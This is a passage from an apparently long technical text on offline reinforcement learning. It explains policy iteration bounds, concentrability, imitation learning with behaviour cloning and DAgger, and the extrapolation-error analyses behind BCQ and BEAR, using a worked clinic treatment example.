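The clinic in the earlier example must use a single stage-2 rule for everyone, either P, which is better for stable patients, or R, which is better for severe ones. It currently gives everyone A and then uses R, with a recovery rate of 0.59. A learner proposes giving B to half the patients and using P. Measured on the clinic's current states, the switch to B lowers the recovery rate by 0.035 and the switch to P raises it by 0.07, so the proposal appears to raise it by 0.035 overall. But the proposal also increases the share of severe patients from 10% to 45%, and the recovery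 rate falls to 0.52.

Conservative policy iteration, the method that Kakade and Langford proposed, moves only part of the way towards such a proposal:

π_new = (1 − α) · π + α · π′

At each decision, the clinic would follow the proposal with probability α and its old policy otherwise. The recovery rate then changes by 0.035α − 0.105α². The first term is the predicted gain, and the second is the loss from state shift, which occurs only when the clinic follows the proposal at both stages. The rate rises for any α between 0 and 1/3, and it rises most at α = 1/6, from 0.59 to 0.593.

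The learner generally does not know the second term, so Kakade and Langford bound it. They multiply values by 1 − γ, which puts the values between 0 and the largest possible reward, R. If the proposal's average advantage on the current states is g, a step of α = (1 − γ)g/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least g²/(8R). These steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and g = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

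The method also needs fresh experience after every step, because it must measure advantages in the states that the latest policy visits. Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can restart the task from states drawn from a distribution of its choice. An offline learner can neither collect new experience nor restart the task. Small steps also don't correct a false estimate. Y wrongly looks better than X in the clinic's log, so even a small step towards Y does harm, though less than a large step would.

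*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no existing version of the method keeps its step-by-step guarantee when the learner approximates the value function, for example with a neural network.

### How far a small change can shift the states

The reasoning behind small steps also applies to methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that one policy's Q-function gives a good estimate of another policy's performance when both produce similar state distributions, and that similar policies guarantee this.

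Suppose two policies choose differently with probability at most ε in any state. After t decisions, the chance that they have differed at least once is at most tε. Until they differ, they visit the same states. Weighting each step by γᵗ and adding up gives a limit on the state shift:

Σ γᵗ · tε = γε/(1−γ)²

This limit counts discounted visits, which total 1/(1−γ) for each policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows 99 of 100 visits to differ, so it guarantees almost nothing even for policies that agree 99% of the time. The limit is this loose partly because it uses tε in place of the exact probability 1 − (1−ε)ᵗ, which would give about 50 visits.

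The rest comes from assuming that a single different choice leads to entirely different states from then on, which is not true in many tasks. In the clinic, replacing X with Y changes no later state, because no decision follows. On the ring of states in the previous section, the two policies usually move in opposite directions but visit every state equally often. The state shift can therefore be small even when the policies are not close, although closeness is enough to keep it small. A method that enforces closeness may rule out harmless improvements.

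### How errors pass through repeated backups

Value iteration computes the optimal values by repeatedly applying the Bellman backup to every state. When there are too many states for this, fitted value iteration computes the backup at a sample of states and fits a function to the results. Each round adds a fitting error that carries into later rounds.

In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (2008), Munos and Szepesvári analysed how these errors accumulate, using a technique that Munos had introduced in 2003. In each round, the error from earlier rounds shrinks by a factor of γ and moves one step back along the transitions of some policy. An error made at one state therefore affects another state's value m rounds later only if some policy could reach the first state from the second in m steps.

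If no fitting error exceeds e in any state, the final policy loses at most about 2γe/(1−γ)² once the number of rounds is large. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because errors accumulate over the rounds, and the other because the policy acts on the resulting values at every decision. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 times e.

A learner cannot usually control its largest error, because regression minimizes an average error over the sampled states. The average may hide a large error in a rare state, and a policy may visit that state often. Munos and Szepesvári measure this risk with c(m), the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can make a state more common after m steps than it is in the sample. They then take a weighted average over m:

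C = (1−γ)² · Σ m · γᵐ⁻¹ · c(m)

The weights add up to 1. C is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how many times more often a policy can visit a state than the state appears in the data. If the fit minimizes squared error, the bound on the loss contains √C as well as the factor 2γ/(1−γ)².

At the clinic's second stage, the ratio for the severe state is at most 4.7, as calculated earlier. The ratio for the stable state is at most 1.08, because at most 90% of patients can become stable, compared with 83% in the log. The coefficient for states is the larger of these two ratios, 4.7.

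Munos and Szepesvári assume a simulator that can try every action in every sampled state, so their coefficient has to cover only states. With a fixed log, it must cover states and actions together. In the clinic, up to 80% of patients could become severe and receive Y, compared with 0.5% in the log, so the ratio is 160. The estimate for Y is too high by 0.5, but averaged over all logged patients the error is only 0.0025. Multiplying that by 160 gives 0.40, exactly the amount by which Q-learning overrated the plan "B, then Y". The clinic is a worst case because the learned policy sends as many patients as possible into the one group where the estimate is wrong.

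The coefficient tends to be small in noisy systems, where no policy can precisely control which states it reaches, but it can be very large in deterministic ones. If a sample covers 1,000 states evenly and some policy can always reach one particular state, the ratio for that state is 1,000. The coefficient also covers every possible policy, including bad ones. If the physicians had never used Y, the coefficient would be infinite, even though the value of "A, then X" could still be estimated accurately from the log. BEAR, a method from 2019, therefore uses a version that counts only policies close to the data.

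Munos and Szepesvári's bound also depends on how well the learner's functions can represent the result of a backup, so good coverage is not enough by itself. The representation error is zero under Bellman completeness. They cite simple examples from the 1990s in which the learner could represent the optimal values exactly, but its estimates still grew without limit because it could not represent the results of the intermediate backups.

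In *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (2007), Antos, Szepesvári and Munos brought the analysis closer to the offline problem by replacing the simulator with a single recorded trajectory of one fixed policy.

### Copying an expert

State shift can cause large losses even when the learner estimates no values. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations, without seeing any rewards. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each recorded state.

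In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that if a learner trained by behaviour cloning errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its expected number of wrong actions over H decisions can grow with the square of H.

1. As long as the learner has made no mistake, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached, and its chance of a mistake is ε.
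2. After a mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration contains. In the worst case it never returns to familiar states, and every later action is wrong too.
3. A first mistake at decision t therefore costs up to H − t + 1.
4. Adding up over all t gives a cost of at most ε · H(H+1)/2, which is of order H²ε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner whose mistakes didn't affect later decisions would average 0.1 mistakes per run. In the worst case, a learner averages 4.9. For H = 200, the figures are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the number of decisions makes the worst case nearly four times as bad. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) gives driving as an example. A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road, where the camera images differ from those the learner was trained on, and the next error becomes more likely.

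### Collecting labels on the learner's own states

The loss in return is much smaller if the learner's error rate is ε in the states that it visits itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves this by replacing the expert with the learner one decision at a time. Each replacement changes the outcome only if the two disagree, which happens with average probability ε. If a single wrong action, with the expert in control afterwards, lowers the expected return by at most u, the H replacements lower it by at most uHε in total. This argument is the performance difference lemma with the expert as the old policy.

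With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for u = 1 and 0.5 for u = 5. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as H. The bound is then 10, which is no better than the quadratic bound.

To achieve a low error rate in its own states, the learner needs to know what the expert would do there. Ross and Bagnell's first solution trained a separate policy for each decision. The learner ran its policies for the first k − 1 decisions, the expert then took over, and the learner trained its k-th policy on what the expert did. This is impractical for long tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replaced it with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which they presented at a conference in 2011:

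1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

They prove that, under standard assumptions about the learning method, at least one of the resulting policies has a cost of order uHε after enough rounds. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner can achieve over all the states collected. If no available policy can copy the expert in all these states, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

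The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human drove the demonstration laps. With behaviour cloning, the kart fell off three or four times per lap, by Bagnell's account, and more human laps did not help because they were all alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of data per round, the kart never fell off.

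In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right in front of one, where it had no example to follow, while DAgger learned to get free. The same experiment tested SEARN, which mixes each new policy into the old one much as conservative policy iteration does. SEARN worked best with α = 0.4 and was unstable with α = 1. On a handwriting task, however, α = 1 did almost as well as the best setting. The program read each word letter by letter, and its previous guess was only a small part of the next input. DAgger also gained little on this task, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Both results fit the theory, since a mistake that barely changes the next input is unlikely to compound.

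DAgger is not an offline method, because it collects data by running the learned policy. In a clinic, that policy would have to treat real patients while physicians recorded what they would have done instead.

### When the quadratic growth disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that learning from demonstrations alone is often not inherently worse than asking the expert for corrections. For more than a decade, many researchers had taken the quadratic growth as evidence that it was. The older argument starts from the error rate per decision, whereas the 2024 paper uses the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at all.

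In a simple case, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner uses 20,000 recorded runs to choose among 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is the expert's own. A candidate that departs from the expert at least once in a share p of all runs matches every recorded run with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates has p above 0.0005 and still matches them all is less than 5%. This chance does not depend on H, the number of decisions in a run. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until the first departure, so p is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. If a departure can spoil the whole run, a learner whose rule has p of at most 0.0005 has an average loss of at most 0.0005H, which grows only linearly with H.

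If the learner instead chooses a separate rule for each of the H decisions, with 1,000 candidates each time, it has 1,000ᴴ combinations to rule out with the same data.

| Bound on the loss | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all decisions | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A separate rule for each decision | 3.4 | 13.4 |

Foster and colleagues prove a general version for learners that minimize the logarithmic loss, as behaviour cloning commonly does in practice. These learners choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is among the candidates, the reward lost is at most of order R · log|Π|/n, where R is now the range of the total reward over a run, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of runs. When each decision can earn up to 1, R equals H, so the bound is linear in H if the policy shares its parameters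 across decisions, as most neural networks do. Foster and colleagues also prove that in this setting no method that queries the expert can do better for every class of policies.

The quadratic growth remains in other settings. It is unavoidable offline without shared parameters, though DAgger helps if the expert can recover from mistakes. If the expert acts partly at random, a learner may need on the order of H² runs even when it can query the expert, although fewer suffice when no single action matters much. If no candidate policy can copy the expert exactly, the resulting error can still be multiplied by H².

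Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other networks on a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was the same for every run length, and the copy's loss did not grow with longer runs. However, each copy had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was guaranteed to be possible. On a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the loss did grow.

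The older experiments did not meet these conditions. The kart's linear controller had to copy a human from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and the expert in Super Mario Bros. had access to the game's internal state, which the learner did not. Bagnell had already written in 2015 that it is generally far too strict to assume the right policy is among the candidates.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study this harder case, which arises, for instance, when a robot has different senses or a different body from the human it copies. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and they argue that it must interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. A program that learns from hospital records is often in the same position, because physicians notice things about their patients that nobody writes down, but the program cannot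 interact with its environment.

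## Deep methods fail on fixed data, and BCQ restricts the actions, 2018 to 2019

By 2018, deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies and Q-functions with neural networks, had produced programs that could play Atari games and control simulated robots. Many of its leading methods were off-policy, so in principle they could learn from data collected by any policy. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on fixed data and found that the methods failed. They proposed Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which restricts the learner to actions like those in the data.

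### Why fixed data seemed to be enough

A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a Q-value for every available action and trains by Q-learning on random samples from its replay buffer of past experience. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is an actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints, where a program cannot compare every option. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* and explained that it can learn a policy's Q-function from transitions that a different policy generated. This works because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the action, whichever policy chose the action, and the learner supplies the next action in the backup. Lillicrap and colleagues considered the ability to design exploration separately from learning an advantage.

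Theorists had already warned that value estimates can grow without limit when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are combined. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this combination the "deadly triad". In a well-known example, a single parameter w gives one state the value w and its successor the value 2w, and all rewards are zero. With γ = 0.99, the target for the earlier state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w is positive, the update raises it, and the next target is higher still. Updates at the successor would pull w back down, but an off-policy learner may make too few of them.

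van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for this effect in 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games. They limited the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million, but they typically came back down, and no run diverged without bound.

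All these programs played the games while they learned. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such programs usually collect data with their current policy plus a little random exploration, so the buffer mostly contains actions close to those the policy would choose. The programs' success was therefore weak evidence that they could learn from data collected by an unrelated policy.

### Three tests on a hopping robot

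Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The offline learner controlled the robot only during evaluation. They ran three tests, each with five random seeds.

| Test | Source of the data | Offline learner's value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another DDPG program experienced in 1 million steps of training, with strong random noise (0.5) added to its actions | Highly unstable |
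| Concurrent | The buffer of a DDPG program that is still training, with weaker noise (0.1); both programs learn from it at the same time | Diverge |
| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained DDPG program | Diverge rapidly |

In each test the offline learner performed far worse than the program that had collected the data. It failed even on the final buffer, which contained a wide variety of states and actions. In the imitation test the log contained only expert behaviour, but the learner soon switched to actions the expert did not take, because its Q-function assigned them higher values.

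The concurrent test is the most surprising because the two programs used the same method and trained on the same transitions. They started from different weights, and only one of them acted. A large gap still separated them in every run, and only the passive program's values diverged. The active program gets corrective feedback because it tries the actions it overrates. The passive program's different starting weights lead it to overrate different actions, which the active program doesn't try.

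Ostrovski and colleagues repeated this test on Atari games and examined how much of the gap comes from bootstrapping. They gave the passive program targets computed by the active program's networks. The passive program then no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it, and they attribute the problem mainly to neural networks extrapolating badly to actions that are rare in the data. The two programs' greedy policies disagreed in more than 75% of states on average, and extra training on the same data made the passive program worse.

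The gap also occurs in methods that learn a simulator from the data and train their policy inside it. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive versions of one such method, DreamerV3, on 31 tasks. The passive versions generally did worse, and when run they reached states that the simulator predicted poorly. In a maze task, the median place on the active version's route had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 and 37 for two passive versions. Adding exploratory data or a small amount of new interaction narrowed the gap.

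### Three causes of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes: absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

Data are absent when the log contains nothing close to the state and action whose value the learner needs, but a neural network will still produce an estimate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the largest possible size, whereas the actions that a Q-function rated highest almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. If the estimates rise in some direction among the recorded actions, the network may continue that trend into a region where there are no data to correct it.

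This can happen without a neural network, and even when the log contains only optimal behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, "left" and "right", and two actions, "go" and "return". The only reward is 1 for choosing "go" in the left state. The best policy chooses "go" in the left state and "return" in the right, and the log contains only these two transitions. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value from recorded uses of the same action in similar states. Because the log contains each action only once, the method gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, "go" is worth 5.26 and "return" 4.74. Both values are correct for the state in which the action was recorded, but the resulting policy chooses "go" in both states, when it should choose "return" in the right state.

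Model bias arises when an action is in the log but the frequencies of its recorded outcomes differ from their true probabilities. This is the error in the clinic's estimate for Y.

Training mismatch means that the network tends to fit the most common cases in the log best. Giving more weight to the cases that the learned policy will encounter helps only if the log contains them.

### When the error disappears

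Fujimoto and colleagues give a formula for how errors pass back to earlier decisions in problems with a finite number of states and actions. Let Q be the true value of following a policy π, and Q̂ its value if the frequencies in the log were the true probabilities. T and T̂ are the probabilities of the next state in these two cases. The error is δ = Q − Q̂, so an overestimate makes δ negative.

The Bellman equation for Q contains the value of the next state, which equals Q̂ + δ. Substituting this and subtracting the Bellman equation for Q̂ gives

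δ(s, a) = Σ [T(s′|s, a) − T̂(s′|s, a)] · [r + γ · Q̂(s′, π)] + γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · δ(s′, π)

The sums run over the possible next states, and (s′, π) means the average over the actions π takes in s′. In the clinic, the error of −0.5 for Y comes entirely from the first sum, and the error of −0.40 for B followed by Y comes entirely from the second.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy's error is zero for every reward function exactly when T̂ equals T for every state-action pair the policy visits. If outcomes are random, matching T exactly may take infinitely many observations. In a deterministic problem, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, one observation of each pair is enough.

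They therefore call a policy batch-constrained if it only ever meets combinations of state and action that the log contains. To find such a policy, they change one detail of Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum now covers only actions logged in state s′. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the target.

The guarantee for this method requires a deterministic problem and coherent data. Data are coherent if, for every next state in the log that doesn't end the task, the log also records an action taken from that state. Complete trajectories are always coherent. Under these conditions, with enough updates and a suitable learning rate, the method converges to the best batch-constrained policy. This policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof works because an environment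 built from the log behaves exactly like the real one for every recorded state and action.

The result can also be better than any recorded trajectory. Suppose one trajectory in a maze runs from the entrance through a junction to a dead end, and another starts elsewhere and runs through the same junction to the exit. The learner can follow the first trajectory to the junction and the second from there to the exit, which a program that copied whole trajectories could not do. The guarantee does not require the log to cover every action or the recorded behaviour to be good.

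### A recorded treatment can still mislead

The guarantee does not apply to the clinic, because patients respond to treatment at random. The constraint allows Y, as does Murphy's restriction to treatments that occur in the data, because physicians gave Y to five severe patients. The method therefore makes the same calculation as ordinary Q-learning and chooses B followed by Y. Excluding unrecorded actions addresses absent data but not model bias.

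A minimum probability works better here. Suppose the learner may use only treatments that the physicians gave to at least 5% of patients in the same state. This excludes Y, which 5 of 170 patients (2.9%) received, but still allows B, at 10%. The severe state is then worth 0.5 under X, so the learner chooses A followed by X, which is the best plan.

This threshold depends on the share of patients in a given state who received a treatment, not the number. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can fail in rare states. If three successive treatments each have a probability of 10%, only one patient in 1,000 receives all three. That patient's next treatment has an estimated probability of 100%, so it passes any threshold even though the log contains only one outcome for it. In one of their small test problems, earlier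 methods found the best policy less often as the log grew, because larger logs included more rare events. Performance recovered only when the log was large enough to show how those events usually turned out. Liu and colleagues instead set a minimum for how often the state and action occur together.

### BCQ with neural networks

With continuous actions, a robot almost never repeats exactly the same movement in exactly the same state. A rule that allows only recorded combinations would leave the learner almost nothing to choose from, so the deep version of BCQ looks for actions that resemble the recorded ones. Each round of training has five steps:

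1. BCQ trains a generative model to produce the kind of action that the log contains in a given state. It uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One compresses a recorded action into a few random numbers, and the other turns such numbers, together with the state, back into an action.
2. For the next state s′ of a logged transition, BCQ feeds random numbers into the second of these networks to draw n candidate actions. The experiments used n = 10.
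3. A perturbation network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension. BCQ trains this network to make changes that raise the Q-value. Small adjustments let the learner find a good action near the samples without having to draw a very large number of them.
4. Two Q-networks, Q₁ and Q₂, rate each adjusted candidate. BCQ combines the lower and the higher rating, and takes the candidate with the highest combined rating.
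5. Both Q-networks train on the resulting target.

The target is

r + γ · max over i of [λ · min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

where i numbers the candidates, Q₁ and Q₂ are the ratings of candidate i in the state s′, and λ is 0.75. As in DQN and DDPG, slowly changing copies of the networks compute the target to keep it stable. When BCQ controls the robot, it again draws ten actions and adjusts them, then takes the one that Q₁ rates highest.

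The settings n and Φ determine how closely BCQ follows the log. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes whatever action the generative model produces, which is essentially behaviour cloning. If n is very large and Φ spans the whole range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning. In a test on expert data, Fujimoto and colleagues found that a larger Φ lowered performance and made the values less stable.

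*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) analyses a simpler version without the perturbation network. It proves that n = 1 gives the value of the behaviour policy, and that as n grows, the value approaches that of the best policy within the behaviour policy's support. The table below applies this version to the clinic, with one Q-function and an exact model of the physicians' choices.

| n | Chance that the samples include Y | Value given to the severe state | Preferred first treatment | True recovery rate |
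|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.51 | A | 0.665 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.58 | A | 0.675 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.78 | B | 0.388 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.80 | B | 0.380 |

With only one sample (n = 1), the learner copies the physicians and gives B to 10% of patients. With n = 10, its samples almost always include A, which it chooses, but it also gives Y to about a quarter of severe patients. From n = 37, the samples include Y so often that the value of the severe state exceeds 0.7, and the learner prefers B as the first treatment. Ghasemipour and colleagues also prove that a larger n never makes the policy worse, but the proof assumes correct values. A small n limits the damage when the estimate for a rare action is wrong.

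### Using the lower of two estimates

The combined rating in step 4 comes from a method for online learning. It counters the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high even when each estimate is right on average.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that actor-critic methods also overestimate action values under some basic assumptions, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates. They observed this in DDPG on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Their method, TD3, has two Q-networks rate the next action and uses the lower rating in the target. The two networks learn from the same buffer, so their errors are not fully independent, and the second rating is sometimes even higher than an inflated first one. Taking the minimum keeps the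 second network from adding to the overestimate. It may make the target too low, but they consider underestimation much less harmful, because the policy avoids actions with low ratings and so does not spread the error.

BCQ also uses the minimum to penalize uncertainty. With λ = 0.75, the combined rating equals the average of the two networks' ratings minus a quarter of the difference between them. An action rated 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.5, so it ranks below an action that both networks rate at 0.55. Two networks with different starting weights tend to disagree more where they have little data, so the rule should steer the policy towards familiar states.

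The rule does not help when both estimates share the same error. In the clinic, two separate Q-tables would settle at 0.8 for Y because both learn from the same five patients. Using disagreement alone was also not enough to keep a policy close to the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained groups of four and ten Q-networks on expert data from Hopper, with a policy that chose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

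*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two problems with maximization. Maximizing selects overestimates in any form of Q-learning, and in offline learning the selected action may also lie outside the data. BCQ addresses the first problem by taking a minimum over its Q-estimates, and the second by using a generative model to keep candidate actions near the data.

### Results on simulated robots

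Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ with DDPG, two forms of behaviour cloning, and a version of DQN that divides each dimension of the action into ten steps. They used Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They added a test with imperfect demonstrations to the three earlier ones. An expert collected 100,000 transitions for it but acted at random 30% of the time, and they added strong noise to its other actions.

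| Test | Result for BCQ |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | At least as good as the behaviour policy, and better than the other methods |
| Concurrent | At least as good as the behaviour policy, and better than the other methods |
| Imitation | At least as good as the behaviour policy, but behaviour cloning did best |
| Imperfect demonstrations | Much better than the noisy expert and the other methods |

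BCQ used the same settings throughout, and its value estimates stayed stable. The benefit of the Q-function is clearest in the test with imperfect demonstrations, where behaviour cloning did poorly because it copied the expert's errors along with the good actions. BCQ could use the rewards to tell the two apart.

The researchers compared BCQ with the average reward over the recorded episodes, which was fairly easy to match in some tests. The recorded episodes included exploration noise, but the researchers tested BCQ without it. In the final buffer, the average also included episodes from early in training, before the program had learned to control the robot. BCQ could therefore beat this average without beating the best policy that contributed to the log.

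BCQ also depended on a good generative model. With slightly different settings, some runs of the concurrent test on HalfCheetah became unstable after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the log.

DDPG also learned from fixed data on two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. The log contained 5,000 steps of random behaviour, enough to cover these small problems. BCQ learned both tasks too, even though the log contained no good behaviour to imitate.

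### Atari games and the variety of the data

Results on Atari games at first seemed to contradict the Hopper tests. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) logged every transition from the full training of DQN agents on 60 games. They then trained new agents offline on these logs, which held 50 million transitions per game, without restricting the actions.

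| Method trained offline | Median score | Games with a higher score than online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimizer | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimizer | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the fully trained online DQN is 100%. QR-DQN estimates the distribution of the total reward instead of just its average, and REM trains on random mixtures of many Q-estimates. Some of the advantage over online DQN may come from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Online DQN used its original optimizer, and switching to Adam by itself raised the offline DQN's median score by more than 28 points. The offline programs also made five times as many updates. Still, the results show that standard methods can learn well from some fixed logs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier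 failures to the size and variety of the data and to the choice of method.

Later that year, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) tested the same kinds of method on less varied data. The researchers trained one DQN program for 10 million steps on each of nine games, then stopped its training and used it to collect 10 million transitions. In 80% of episodes it made a random move a fifth of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. They argue that this setup is closer to practice, where a company often runs a single policy for a fixed period.

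DQN, QR-DQN and REM performed poorly on these logs. QR-DQN was the best of the three, but it generally scored below even the noisy behaviour policy. KL-Control, an existing method for fixed data, penalizes departures from the behaviour policy. It often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates fell without limit. It performed well only in Enduro and Seaquest, where its values stayed stable.

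The researchers also introduced a simpler BCQ for tasks with a limited number of actions. Since a network can give the probability of every action directly, this version needs neither sampling nor perturbation. It allows an action a in state s only if

G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ

where G is a behaviour cloning network and the maximum runs over all actions â. The threshold is thus relative to the most common action. With τ = 0 the method is Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it copies the most common action. The experiments used τ = 0.3. This version also replaces the weighted minimum with Double DQN, in which the current network picks the next action and an older copy of it supplies the value.

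Discrete BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games. In most of them, however, it only matched the behaviour policy without its random moves, which the researchers describe as closer to robust imitation than to true offline learning. The threshold of 0.3 helps explain this. In a game with two actions, a policy that moves at random a fifth of the time chooses its preferred action in 90% of cases and the other in 10%. The ratio of the less preferred action to the preferred one is then 0.11, which is below the threshold, and it is lower in games with more actions. If the cloning network were exact, BCQ would have only one permitted action in each state, and the Q-function would not affect the choice.

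In the clinic, the threshold also removes the rarer treatment at each stage, since the ratio of B to A is 100/900, or 0.11, at the first stage and the ratio of Y to X is 5/165, or 0.03, at the second. The learner therefore gives A and then X, which is the best plan only because the physicians usually chose well. If they had given B to 900 patients and A to 100, the threshold would have removed A. The learner would then have chosen B followed by X, with a recovery rate of 0.54 instead of 0.68, despite having accurate results for 100 patients on the better treatment. Critics of BCQ soon objected that it stays too close to the data.

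## Keeping the learned policy near the logged one, 2019 to 2021

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues argued in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) that BCQ keeps the learned policy closer to the behaviour policy than necessary. Their method, BEAR, aims to let the policy choose freely among all actions that the behaviour policy takes reasonably often. By 2021, BRAC and TD3+BC had followed, with simpler penalties for departing from the logged behaviour.

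### An error that more data do not cure

Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method, on fixed expert data from HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The learned policies still had negative returns. The estimated values of these policies were positive and so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Larger datasets did not close the gap between the estimated values and the actual returns.

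In HalfCheetah, the harmful errors concern actions that the expert hardly ever takes, so more data from the same expert provide little information about them. The Bellman backup still uses the estimated values of these actions, so a network can fit its targets well while its estimates drift away from the true values. Kumar and colleagues call this bootstrapping error. Overfitting looks similar, but it occurs when a network fits the accidents of a small sample and then predicts poorly on new cases from the same source, so a larger sample helps.

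To see how it accumulates, let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate after k rounds and the true optimal value Q\*. Let δₖ(s, a) be the Bellman error, the distance between the new estimate and an exact backup of the previous one. An exact backup leaves Q\* unchanged, so ζₖ is at most δₖ plus the distance between the exact backups of the previous estimate and of Q\*. Those two backups contain the same reward and differ only in the value of the next state. Two maxima can differ by no more than the largest difference between the values being compared, so

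ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · E[max ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over next states and the maximum runs over the actions a′. Kumar and colleagues print the maximum outside the average, but the derivation puts it inside. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible next state.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the estimates start out correct. Each round adds an error of 0.01 for logged actions and 1 for unlogged ones, which training never corrects.

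| Round | Limit on error, unlogged actions | Limit on error, logged actions | Logged actions, if backups use only logged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 1.98 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 3.94 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
| Many | 100 | 99 | 1 |

By the second round, the error limit for logged actions has grown a hundredfold, even though the network still fits their targets to within 0.01. The last column shows error relative to the best policy that uses only logged actions. Real errors may partly cancel, but taking the maximum over actions favours overestimates, which tend to add up.

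### What a restriction gains and what it costs

Limiting the backup to certain policies keeps these errors out, but it may also exclude the best policy. The main theorem in the BEAR paper combines both effects. Up to a constant factor, the final error in value is at most

γ/(1−γ)² · C · D + L/(1−γ)

- C is the concentrability coefficient for states, counting only the allowed policies.
- D is the average Bellman error over the logged states when an allowed policy picks the worst actions it can.
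- L is the largest loss in any state from limiting a single backup to the allowed policies.

Allowing more policies can raise C and D, but it can only lower L.

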